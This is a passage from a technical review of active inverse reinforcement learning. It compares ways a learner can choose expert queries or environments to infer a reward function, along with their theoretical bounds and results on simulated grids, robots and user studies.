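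In 100 random 8 × 8 grids, the simulated expert needed about two cuts on average to label all eight steps of a trajectory. A learner that used policy entropy and received eight demonstrated actions per round did better at first than the one that received these critiques, since a demonstration identifies the right action and a "bad" label rules out only one. By the twelfth round, the learner that received critiques had nearly caught up. Critiques did better per unit of effort, but only because Cui and Niekum counted a cut as the same effort as a demonstrated action and didn't count the effort of watching the trajectory.

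Their model of the labels is also wrong when actions are tied. It sets the probability that an action is labelled good equal to the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose it. In the jail, all five actions are optimal, yet under the model the expert would label each of them bad 80% of the time.

Brown and colleagues tested a faster version, in which the learner starts at the state with the highest value at risk and shows what its current policy would do from there. The learner improved less per critique than with Cui and Niekum's method, but it chose a query in 0.01 seconds instead of 866.

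### Learning the reward and finding mistakes

Bajgar and colleagues propose two scores, one for each reason to learn a reward. Reward-EIG is the EIG about the reward R, applied to a demonstration from $s_0$:

$$\text{Reward-EIG}(s_0)=I(\tau;R\mid s_0,D)$$

This method doesn't ask for demonstrations from the jail, because they would provide no information. But if the aim is to train a good apprentice, it can waste queries on states where the best action is already clear.

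Suppose β = 1 and the first action in some state is certainly better than the second, by either 0.1 or 3. The expert would pick it 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 95% if it is 3, so a reply provides 0.19 bits about the reward. In another state, one of two actions is better by 0.5, but the learner doesn't know which, and a reply provides only 0.04 bits. A learner using Reward-EIG would therefore ask about the first state, where the apprentice already acts correctly. Only a reply in the second state could improve the apprentice, by lowering its expected regret there from 0.25 to 0.19.

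Another possible score, the information a demonstration would give about the apprentice's regret, fails when that regret is already certain. Suppose the apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, one worth +50 and the other −100, and doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action, because a risky action is worth −25 on average. Its regret is then 50 whichever risky action is the good one, so the score is zero, even though a single demonstration could show the apprentice how to gain 50.

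PAC-EIG avoids this by considering each alternative action separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means that the apprentice's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ on the learner's posterior. The immediate regret relative to an alternative action a is what the apprentice loses by taking its own action π(s) once instead of a, if everyone acts optimally afterwards:

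$$r(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

The learner sorts each of these losses into one of three classes. The apprentice's choice is "correct" relative to a if the loss is zero, "approximately correct" if the loss is below (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. With E as the full list of classes for all states and actions, the score is

$$\text{PAC-EIG}(s_0)=I(\tau;E\mid s_0,D)$$

In the example with the safe action, the loss relative to each gamble is either 50 or 0, so the learner now has something to learn from a demonstration. While it is still asking questions, the apprentice also takes the action most likely to be the best in every state, even if another has a higher expected return. This rule is for choosing queries, and the final apprentice need not follow it.

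At the two forks, with β = 1, PAC-EIG is 0.87 bits at the first and almost exactly 1 bit at the second, because the expert is less likely to make a mistake with a loss of 20 than one with a loss of 4. The learner correctly asks at the second fork. Bajgar and colleagues define "correct" and "approximately correct" as separate classes, so the first fork remains uncertain however large ε is. They nevertheless say that the learner would choose the second fork only if ε were large enough to make the first fork's loss acceptable, and would otherwise be indifferent. Keeping the classes separate is a weakness of the score, because it also rewards the learner for finding out about mistakes too small to matter.

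A second weakness is that PAC-EIG treats mistakes in all states alike, including states the apprentice hardly ever visits. The apprentice's total regret is a weighted sum of its immediate regrets:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_s \nu(s)\,\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

The occupancy ν(s) is the expected discounted number of times the apprentice visits state s. A variant of PAC-EIG multiplies each immediate regret by ν(s) before sorting it into a class, so mistakes in rarely visited states count for less.

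In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues pursued both aims with a faster method of approximating the posterior. The learner picks the starting state where a demonstration should either reduce its uncertainty most or improve the apprentice most. The apprentice can be judged by its average return or by its worst outcomes.

### A bound on the number of queries

Choosing queries by action entropy can leave a learner stuck forever. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG avoids this if the posterior is computed exactly and the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. They show that high regret implies a bad state, which guarantees a minimum expected information gain per query and so limits the number of queries.

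If no single choice by the apprentice loses more than Δ, its total regret is at most

$$\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

A regret of ε therefore requires at least one state where the apprentice's choice loses (1 − γ)ε or more. With γ = 0.9, a regret of 0.1 requires a choice that loses at least 0.01.

Suppose the apprentice has not met the PAC target, so its regret is at least ε with probability greater than δ. Each candidate reward that gives this much regret has at least one bad state. The probabilities that each of the |S| states is bad therefore add up to more than δ, so at least one state is bad with probability at least δ/|S|.

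In that state, two explanations are both still possible. The apprentice's action may be the best one. Since the apprentice picked the likeliest of |A| actions, this has probability at least 1/|A|. Or some particular alternative may beat it by at least (1 − γ)ε, which has probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)). Under the first explanation, the expert picks the apprentice's action at least as often as the alternative. Under the second, the expert picks the alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as often. The expert's reply is therefore evidence about which explanation is right, and Bajgar and colleagues show that it provides at least this much information:

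$$\text{EIG}_{\min}=\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

As long as the target is unmet, the best query yields at least this much information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The learner has only a finite amount of uncertainty to remove. In every state, the apprentice could take any of |A| actions, and each has |A| − 1 alternatives, which makes |S||A|(|A| − 1) comparisons in all. Each falls into one of three classes and so has an entropy of at most ln 3. Dividing the total by the minimum gain gives a limit on the expected number of queries N:

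$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

The three classes make this last step possible. A continuous reward has no finite entropy to use up, so the same count wouldn't limit how many queries a learner using Reward-EIG makes.

The limit is extremely loose. The 6 × 6 grid with the jail has 36 states and 5 actions, and the experiments used β = 4 and (1 − γ)ε = 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the learner gains at least 0.0000000007 nats from each query, out of a possible 791, so it needs at most 1.2 trillion queries. In the experiments, it found an optimal policy on this grid within ten demonstrations.

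Most of the excess comes from how the formula counts comparisons rather than from the expert's mistakes. If the expert never erred and a failure probability of 50% were acceptable, the formula would still allow 365 million queries. With such an expert, a learner could find an optimal policy by asking once in each of the 36 states. The formula treats 720 comparisons as if they could all vary independently, but this grid has only three unknown rewards.

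Bajgar and colleagues give smaller constants in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version, which would lower the limit to about 46 billion. That version counts the comparisons for only one apprentice policy, whereas the longer version accounts for changes in the policy as the learner gathers data.

They describe their result as the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, but Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of queries for an active learner whose expert sometimes picks a suboptimal action. In their model, all suboptimal actions in a state are equally likely, however bad they are. The newer result is therefore better described as a guarantee for Boltzmann-rational experts.

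### Results on simulated grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the scores in three kinds of grid and ran each experiment with 16 random seeds. The simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational, and the learner knew their β.

On the grid with the jail, each query produced a whole trajectory. Action entropy chose the jail every time, and the learner never improved. With either Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

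In the second kind of grid, each of 100 squares had its own random reward, the apprentice could start from only two of them, and each query produced a single action. The occupancy-weighted version of PAC-EIG did best by a wide margin. By the fiftieth query, the apprentice had no regret, and the learner's posterior probability of a regret above 0.1 was less than 10%. Value at risk did about as well as Reward-EIG at reducing uncertainty about the reward, but both left the apprentice with more regret.

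The weighting explains this win. From two starting squares, a good policy passes through only a small part of the grid, and the learner can ignore the rest. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and value at risk. The journal version attributes the win to plain PAC-EIG, but the longer version makes clear that the learner used the weights. The theorem is about the unweighted score, so it does not cover the weighted score that won.

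The third kind was an 8 × 8 grid where the apprentice could start anywhere and the expert made more mistakes (β = 2). Value at risk roughly matched Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, and all three beat policy entropy, action entropy and random queries. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG also led to similar regret and similar uncertainty about the reward. When the apprentice can start in any square, nearly every reward affects how well it does, so the two aims require much the same queries. Action entropy stopped helping after about 50 queries because the learner kept returning to squares where several actions were almost equally good.

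These results favour value at risk as a simple default when every state matters, because it has a stopping rule and performs as well as the information-based scores. They favour occupancy weights when the apprentice will use only part of the environment.

### Asking only about what separates the best policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give another answer to the difference between learning a reward and learning to act. Their method handles ratings and comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it addresses the same problem. The learner first draws up a short list of policies that might be optimal, by sampling rewards from its posterior and planning for each. It then chooses a query in two steps. Let G(π) be the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is. The learner picks the two policies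 whose difference in return is most uncertain:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\,H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\mid D\big)$$

It then picks the query q whose reply y would reveal most about that difference:

$$q=\arg\max_{q}\,I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y\mid q,D\big)$$

Their example is a robot that collects food for someone with unknown tastes. The map has four items, and the robot has time for only four moves. Only two plans could be best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. Learning the whole reward would require asking about all four items, but finding the best plan requires asking about only these two.

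Suppose the four ratings have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the expert's replies have noise variance 1, and two plans differ only in that one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. Asking about any item provides 0.5 bits of information about the reward. Asking about the apple or the corn also provides 0.21 bits about the difference between the plans' rewards, while asking about the cherry or the pear provides none.

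Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct score, the information gained about which policy is optimal. They rejected it because the learner would have to track a distribution over all policies and would use queries to choose between policies of nearly equal value. Working with differences in return avoids the second problem, since there is little uncertainty to remove about the difference between two policies that have almost the same return under every candidate reward.

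The experiments used simulated feedback. In one task, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rated short clips of its behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 queries, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the learner chose its queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| By information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
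| By information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with the list of policies drawn up only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by how much they would reveal about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. The learner spread its questions along the entire corridor, including parts that were irrelevant to improving its current policy. With the two-step method, it asked first about clips near the starting position, then about clips farther along as the robot learned to walk farther. This produced a much better policy, though the final reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall.

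The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulation, the method was only slightly better than choosing queries for the information they give about the reward. In eight standard locomotion tasks with a neural network as the reward model, it learned faster on average but did worse than random queries in a few tasks. It is also slow, because the learner has to keep planning new policies. The swimming task took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Drawing up the list of policies only once cut this to 20 hours but lost much of the advantage.

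Lindner and colleagues point out that a reward learned this way may not work well in other environments. The food-collecting robot, for example, never learns what the pear is worth, so it would have to start asking again if someone removed a wall and put the pear within reach. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert acts, and aims for a reward that still works after such changes.

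## Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

A learner that can choose only where the expert starts cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior from every starting state. On the mud grid, for example, an error-free expert takes the same detour whether the penalty for mud is 2 or 200. To tell these penalties apart, the learner has to change the grid.

Suppose the grid has a third row of plain squares, and the learner can put up walls. If it walls off the middle square of the second row, the detour takes six moves and is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. Crossing the mud is worth 9 plus the mud's weight, so the expert now crosses if that weight is above −3.10. An expert with a penalty of 2 would cross, and one with a penalty of 200 would still go round.

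If the mud penalty exceeds 9, the expert would rather never reach the goal than cross the mud, so no arrangement of walls can distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 200. To distinguish them, the learner has to change what the actions do. Suppose the only way to the goal is a step that lands in mud one time in ten and on dry ground otherwise. The step's expected return is 9 minus a tenth of the penalty, so the expert takes it when the penalty is 10 and refuses it when the penalty is 200.

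This approach makes sense when changing the environment is easier than getting more of the expert's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robotics lab, which can easily change the position, mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

### Seven tasks, however many states

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how a learner can search for every state's reward at the same time. The expert performs a series of tasks, each consisting of an environment and a task reward that the learner knows. The expert maximises the sum of the task reward and their own reward, θ, which is the only unknown. In parallel parking, for example, the task reward might be for getting into the space, while θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

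Each state's θ lies between −1 and 1. Adding the same constant to every state's θ doesn't change which behavior is optimal, so the learner can fix one reference state's reward at 0. It then builds an environment in which the expert, in every other state, can either stay there or move permanently to the reference state. If the task reward in state s is R(s), staying gives a reward of θ(s) + R(s) at every step and leaving gives 0. An expert who stays therefore shows that θ(s) is at least −R(s), and one who leaves shows that it is at most −R(s).

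The learner sets −R(s) to the midpoint of the range where θ(s) could still lie, so each task halves the range. The table shows the first three tasks for two states, mud (θ = −0.62) and gravel (θ = 0.30).

| Task | Task reward for mud | Expert in mud | Range left for mud | Task reward for gravel | Expert on gravel | Range left for gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 |
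| 2 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |

After seven tasks, the range for each state's reward is 2/2⁷ = 0.016 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true reward. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tasks regardless of the number of states, because the expert's behaviour in each task halves the range for every state at once.

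Amin and colleagues make the strong assumption that the learner sees how often the expert's policy visits every state, with starting positions spread over all the states. If each demonstration were a single trajectory, the learner could use it to answer the question for only one state, and 100 states would take 7 × 99 = 693 demonstrations.

The construction also assumes that the expert never errs. By the seventh task, θ(s) + R(s) is within 0.016 of zero, so a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 would choose correctly at most 54% of the time. Finally, the learner must be able to set any task, including tasks in an environment where every state is one step from the reference state.

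The learner doesn't need task rewards if it completely controls the transition probabilities, as Amin and Singh had shown a year earlier. It first finds the best and worst states through knockout tournaments. In each round, it pairs up the remaining states and lets the expert either stay or switch within each pair. It then offers the expert a gamble in every other state. One action keeps the expert there, and the other leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The learner adjusts α for each state by binary search until the expert is nearly indifferent. With 100 states, the tournaments take at most 14 environments, and the gambles take another 6 to reach an accuracy of 0.01. Without a task reward, the learner can't determine the scale of the rewards, so it assigns 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best.

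A learner may be unable to change the environment but free to set the task reward. Amin and colleagues prove that such a learner can identify the unknown reward if the available policies differ enough in how often they visit each state. If the expert's actions have no effect on the environment, the learner learns nothing, whatever task reward it sets.

### When someone else sets the tasks

Most learners cannot choose their tasks. Amin and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses each task, and ask how many mistakes the learner can make. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If that policy would lose more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the expert demonstrates the task; otherwise the expert gives no demonstration.

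Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward function still possible, and the apprentice acts on the one at its centre. When the expert objects, the demonstrated behaviour must be better than the apprentice's under the true reward, although it was no better under the central one. The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a minimum proportion, and reward functions very close to the true one always survive, so the mistakes must end. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes M satisfies

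$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

They also prove that any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In the proof, an adversary tests one state's reward at a time, always against a value that the reward is equally likely to be above or below, so the apprentice is wrong about half the time. Each pass through the states halves the range of possible rewards for every state, and the adversary can make about log₂(1/ε) passes.

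For 100 states and ε = 0.01, the upper bound is about 164,000 mistakes and the lower bound is a few hundred. Seven chosen tasks provide 693 yes-or-no answers, so most of the reduction from the lower bound to seven comes from asking about every state at once.

Both bounds assume that the expert reveals a whole policy. If the expert gives only a trajectory, Amin and colleagues have the expert start from the state where the apprentice made a mistake, since a trajectory from the usual starting state might never reach it. The learner then collects a batch of mistakes before cutting the ellipsoid, and the bound grows to about d²/ε².

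An apprentice that makes few mistakes may still know little about the reward. If the adversary always sets the same task, the apprentice can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more about the reward.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for a learner that can move only a few walls and so can't run a binary search on every state. The learner keeps the polytope of rewards that fit all the behaviour so far. For each available environment, it considers every remaining reward as the possible true one and computes the smallest volume that the expert's behaviour could remove from the polytope. It then chooses the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

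Removing volume misleads the learner when the expert makes mistakes, as the coin-flip question showed, but the expert here makes none. The learner can also measure volume under any prior, and the volume removed is then the prior probability of the rewards ruled out.

Volume removal has diminishing returns, because an environment never removes more after other observations than it would have before them. Amin and Singh use this to prove that the greedy rule is nearly optimal. If the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a given share of the prior probability with n environments, the greedy learner removes at least that share minus ε with n ln(1/ε) environments. For example, the greedy learner needs about 46 environments to come within 0.01 of what the best strategy guarantees with 10.

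The rule was tested on 10 × 10 grids where the learner could place walls. One square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. The error was the largest mistake in the inferred reward of any square. The best of many attempts to infer the reward from one maze had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. With an error near 1, the learner could still mistake some squares worth 1 for squares worth 0. The greedy learner's error fell to about 1 after 16 mazes, although it chose each maze from only ten random candidates.

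### Sending the expert where the apprentice would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the error-free expert and give the learner a posterior. Their rule looks for the environment in which the apprentice, doing as well as it can on that posterior, would have the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

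T is the environment's transition probabilities, $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the value of policy π there under reward R, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best achievable value. The expectation is over the posterior. The policy that is best for the average reward achieves the inner minimum, as we saw earlier, and the outer maximum makes this a maximin rule.

This example uses the mud grid with three rows again, where the mud is either harmless or has weight −4. The table gives the apprentice's expected regret in three layouts, first when the two possibilities are equally likely and then after the expert has stepped down once in the layout without walls.

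| Layout | Worth of the detour | Regret at even odds | Regret after one step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 7.29 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Middle square of the second row walled off | 5.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Middle squares of both lower rows walled off | no detour | 0 | 0 |

The learner first asks for a demonstration without walls. If the expert moves down, the learner is 86% sure that the mud is penalized, and the apprentice would take the detour even if it were longer. If the mud is in fact harmless, that mistake loses more reward when the detour has six moves, so the learner puts up a wall and asks again. It never picks the third layout, where crossing the mud is best under both candidates.

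Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximum regret falls to zero, the average reward produces an optimal policy in every available environment, but they do not bound how many demonstrations this takes. The rule also shares a weakness with value at risk, because it measures how much the apprentice could lose but not how much of that loss a demonstration would remove.

If the learner can set the transitions in each state separately, it can find a good environment by sweeping through the states and choosing the highest-regret transitions in each. Otherwise it has to plan a policy for every combination of environment and sampled reward.

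The main illustration is a maze with three goals worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The expert walks to the nearest goal. The learner can move obstacles but not goals or lava, and it sees two trajectories per maze. In a fixed maze, it discovers only the nearest goal. With three chosen mazes, it found all three goals and most of the lava, because each new maze blocked the way to the goals already found. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and in a second version of the maze, eight random layouts were not enough. These are individual runs, so they illustrate how the method works but are weaker evidence of how many demonstrations it saves.

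For larger problems, they replaced the posterior with a rough approximation. The learner fits one reward network to all the demonstrations and a separate reward network to the demonstrations from each environment. It then picks the environment where the shared reward performs worst when measured by the separate rewards. They tested this on a continuous maze and on three simulated robots from a standard physics benchmark, with altered gravity and body parts. Each method received 50 trajectories in total. The table shows the average return in ten environments where the learner had never seen the expert, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

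| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |
| Imitation by adversarial training | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |

Demonstrations from several environments clearly helped. A reward learned from one environment transferred poorly, and in the maze, more trajectories did not improve it significantly.

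The evidence that choosing the environments helps is weaker. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method beats random environments in most cases, with HalfCheetah as the exception. In the unseen environments, though, random selection also scored slightly higher on Hopper, and the method's leads in the maze and on Swimmer were less than twice their standard errors. The method's advantage was larger in the environments the learner could choose from, where it scored 80 on Swimmer and random selection scored 45.

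On Swimmer, plain imitation beat every method that learned a reward. Under altered gravity and body shapes, it even outscored experts trained for those conditions. Learning a reward for transfer is worthwhile only when the right behaviour changes with the environment.

### Curvature as a measure of information

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) provides the guarantee that the regret rule lacks. The learner chooses from a finite list of dynamics and aims to learn a reward that works well under all of them. The reward is linear in known features with unknown weights w. The expert is entropy-regularized, with a known parameter η that has the same role as β.

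The method starts with $V^*_T(w)$, the best value the expert can achieve under dynamics T, including the bonus for randomness. Its matrix of second derivatives is the curvature:

$$C_T=\nabla_w^2\,V^*_T(w)$$

Curvature measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a small change in the weights. Multiplying it by η gives the Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. If the curvature is zero in some direction, as it is for potential shaping, no number of demonstrations under T will reveal anything about that direction.

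For a single choice between crossing the mud and going round it, the curvature for the mud's weight is ηp(1 − p), where p is the probability of crossing. If the true weight is −4 and η = 1, going from no walls to one wall raises p from 9% to 29% and the curvature from 0.08 to 0.21, so the learner needs about 40% as many demonstrations for the same precision.

Curvature is highest when the expert is undecided, because a slightly different weight would make the expert prefer one option. This is consistent with what we found about coin-flip questions, since the expert in that example would have been undecided under every candidate reward.

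Let e be the error in the learner's estimate of the weights. If e is small, the apprentice's regret under dynamics T is about ½eᵀC_T e. The matrix C_T therefore describes both how much regret an error causes under T and how fast demonstrations under T would correct it. This is why a rule based on information can control regret here, even though gaining information and reducing regret were often different goals in a single environment.

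To compare dynamics, the learner adds up the curvature from all its demonstrations so far. With C as this sum, the gain of T is

$$g(T)=\max_{e}\frac{e^\top C_T\,e}{e^\top C\,e}$$

Suppose there are two weights, and the learner has collected 16 units of curvature for the first and 1 for the second. One set of dynamics would add 4 units for the first weight, and another would add 0.5 for the second. Their gains relative to the curvature already collected are 4/16 = 0.25 and 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the learner picks the second set of dynamics, although it adds less information.

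The first part of the proof shows that, with high probability, eᵀCe stays below some limit b², which means that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the learner has more information. The regret under T is then at most g(T)b², and the learner requests a demonstration under the T with the highest g(T).

The experiments used a variant of the gain that accounts for all directions, and the proof also covers this variant. For a learner whose posterior is Gaussian with precision ηC, the variant is exactly twice the expected information gain (EIG) in nats, so in effect the learner chose its dynamics by EIG.

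### The warm-up and the bound

The curvature depends on the weights the learner is trying to find, so the learner has to compute the gains from its current estimate, which may be badly wrong at first. The proof therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through the listed dynamics until it has enough information in every direction they can reveal. From then on, the estimated curvature is within a constant factor of the true curvature.

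After the warm-up, every choice with a high gain adds substantially to the learner's information in some direction. If the list can reveal $d_U$ independent directions, this can't go on for long before all the gains are small. After n rounds of m trajectories each, the highest regret on the list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

Here $d_\star$ is an effective number of parameters, which is larger when the environment is noisy. The bound holds if the warm-up uses at most half the rounds and $m$ is not too large. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The number of dynamics on the list does not appear in it.

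Under rotation, the learner has seen each of K dynamics n/K times, so no gain exceeds K/n and the bound contains K in place of $d_U$. The theorem therefore gives active selection a better bound only when the list has more dynamics than there are directions to learn. The paper's first experiment had 10 dynamics and 100 reward parameters, most of which the learner could identify. The theorem therefore does not predict the advantage that active selection showed in that experiment.

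With the experiments' settings (100 steps per trajectory and η = 20), the learner would also need more than ten million rounds to meet the warm-up condition, but the experiments ran for 100. The researchers acknowledge that the required warm-up is conservative, and in practice they set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

Under dynamics outside the list, the regret has a second part that does not shrink with more demonstrations. It comes from directions that none of the listed dynamics provide information about. If gravel never appears in any layout on the list, the demonstrations will teach the learner nothing about gravel, however well it chooses among the layouts. Only a better list can reduce this part. An expert who departs from the assumed model adds a further error that more demonstrations also do not reduce.

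### Twenty demonstrations instead of a hundred

The first experiment used randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers built lists of ten dynamics, and the lists differed in how much each dynamics revealed that the others did not. When all ten were equivalent, every method performed about the same, since there was nothing to gain by choosing. When they were about equally different from one another, the gain rule was close to rotation. The gain rule helped most when the differences were uneven. In that case, the learner concentrated on dynamics whose rewards transferred well to the rest of the list and on the one most unlike the others.

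The table shows the worst regret under 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| How the learner chose the dynamics | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| By gain, from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| By rotation for a third of the rounds, then by gain | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| By the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| By rotation throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
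| One fixed choice, made at random | 18.2 | 24.4 |

On the evenly diverse list, nearly all the benefit came from using several dynamics, and the regret rule did slightly worse than rotation. On the unevenly diverse list, choosing by gain cut regret by about a third compared with rotation.

The proof requires a warm-up, but the learner did best without one. On the unevenly diverse lists, a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds raised the final regret by about 15%, and rotating throughout roughly tripled it. The researchers suggest this may be because the gain rule tends to pick dynamics that reveal new directions first, so it already does what the warm-up would do.

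In the second experiment, the learner chose from 100 mazes of 7 × 7 squares, with three goals where the expert received a reward for waiting. When the learner chose by gain from the start, it needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that rotation reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection also performed better with lists of 5 and 20 mazes.

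The learner can also plan the whole sequence of environments before it sees any demonstrations, by computing the curvature as if all rewards were zero. This would suit an expert who is available only once. Planning ahead worked nearly as well as choosing step by step on the random problems, but it did worse than rotation on the mazes. The best maze to show next depends on where the goals are, which a plan made in advance can't take into account.

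### Can a maze without a solution be informative?

About a third of the 100 mazes had no solution because walls cut the expert off from every goal. The gain rule often picked these mazes. But Kleine Buening and colleagues, in a paper that shares two authors with this study, criticise random mazes because some are unsolvable and so, they say, provide no information.

The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized models both predict that the expert will move at random in a maze where no reachable square is worth more than another. A Boltzmann-rational expert does so because all actions have equal value, and an entropy-regularized expert does so because only the entropy of its policy can still increase its objective. Under either model, random movement is evidence that none of the reachable squares is a goal.

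Suppose walls confine the expert to two squares, A and B, and at each step they can stay or switch. The first candidate reward is zero everywhere, and the second gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational expert would end a step in B 50% of the time under the first candidate and 73% under the second. A hundred steps of random movement would typically shift the odds by a factor of more than 100,000 in favour of the first candidate.

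The claim that unsolvable mazes carry no information is therefore too strong for the expert that Kleine Buening and colleagues assume. It is true if the expert can't move at all, as in one environment that they deliberately included as a useless option. It is nearly true if the walls let the expert reach only a few squares and the learner already knows their rewards. An error-free expert with no fixed way of breaking ties is also less informative, since it might stand still on a square when it is indifferent between that square and others.

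The papers do differ in how they measure success. Under ordinary regret, an apprentice loses nothing in a maze where all reachable squares are equally good, whatever it does, so it doesn't need to learn that they are equal. The entropy-regularized value includes the bonus for randomness, which an apprentice gives up if it heads for a goal that doesn't exist. Under the gain rule, it is therefore worth checking that ordinary squares are equally good, and the quickest way to do so is to watch an expert wander over all of them. These mazes are less useful if the apprentice only needs to reach goals.

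### Imagining environments for comparisons

The environment also limits what a comparison can reveal. If a delivery robot's map has no grass, neither of the routes it compares crosses grass, so the user's answer can't show how much they mind it. The robot can find out without building a new environment, by drawing a map with grass and asking which of two routes the user would prefer there.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and the two trajectories together to maximize the answer's EIG. For a given environment, the learner samples reward weights from its posterior and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. It plans the best trajectory for each and picks the pair whose comparison would be most informative. The trajectories differ because they are planned for different candidate rewards, much as in the disagreement score. An outer search for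 the best environment fits a Gaussian process to the scores of the environments tried so far, then tries one whose predicted score is high or very uncertain.

The experiments used ten simulated users in each of three tasks. A spacecraft had to land in varying wind, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over certain objects, and a delivery robot had to choose between types of terrain. The correlation between the true and the learned reward reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table task and 0.906 for delivery, higher than for two methods that kept the environment fixed. Removing either the environment search or the planning from different candidates made learning slower or less accurate.

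To test whether the search mattered, Tung and colleagues also tried the same number of randomly chosen environments. These did worse except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did as well as the full method. Those trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so their features varied more.

In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per method for the table and delivery tasks. The researchers compared the full method with random trajectories in random environments and with trajectories planned from the average reward in a fixed environment.

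| | Full method | Random trajectories and environments | Average reward, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Median correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences in correlation between the full method and the others were all statistically significant, except the difference from random trajectories at the table. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with the full method. The delivery routes that had done well with simulated users did worse with real users, who found the routes hard to interpret.

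The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that they could check the learned reward against a known answer. The study therefore tested how well people can convey a preference they have been given, which may be simpler than their own. It also had no comparison group with well-planned trajectories in random environments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the environment.

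## How many questions active selection saves

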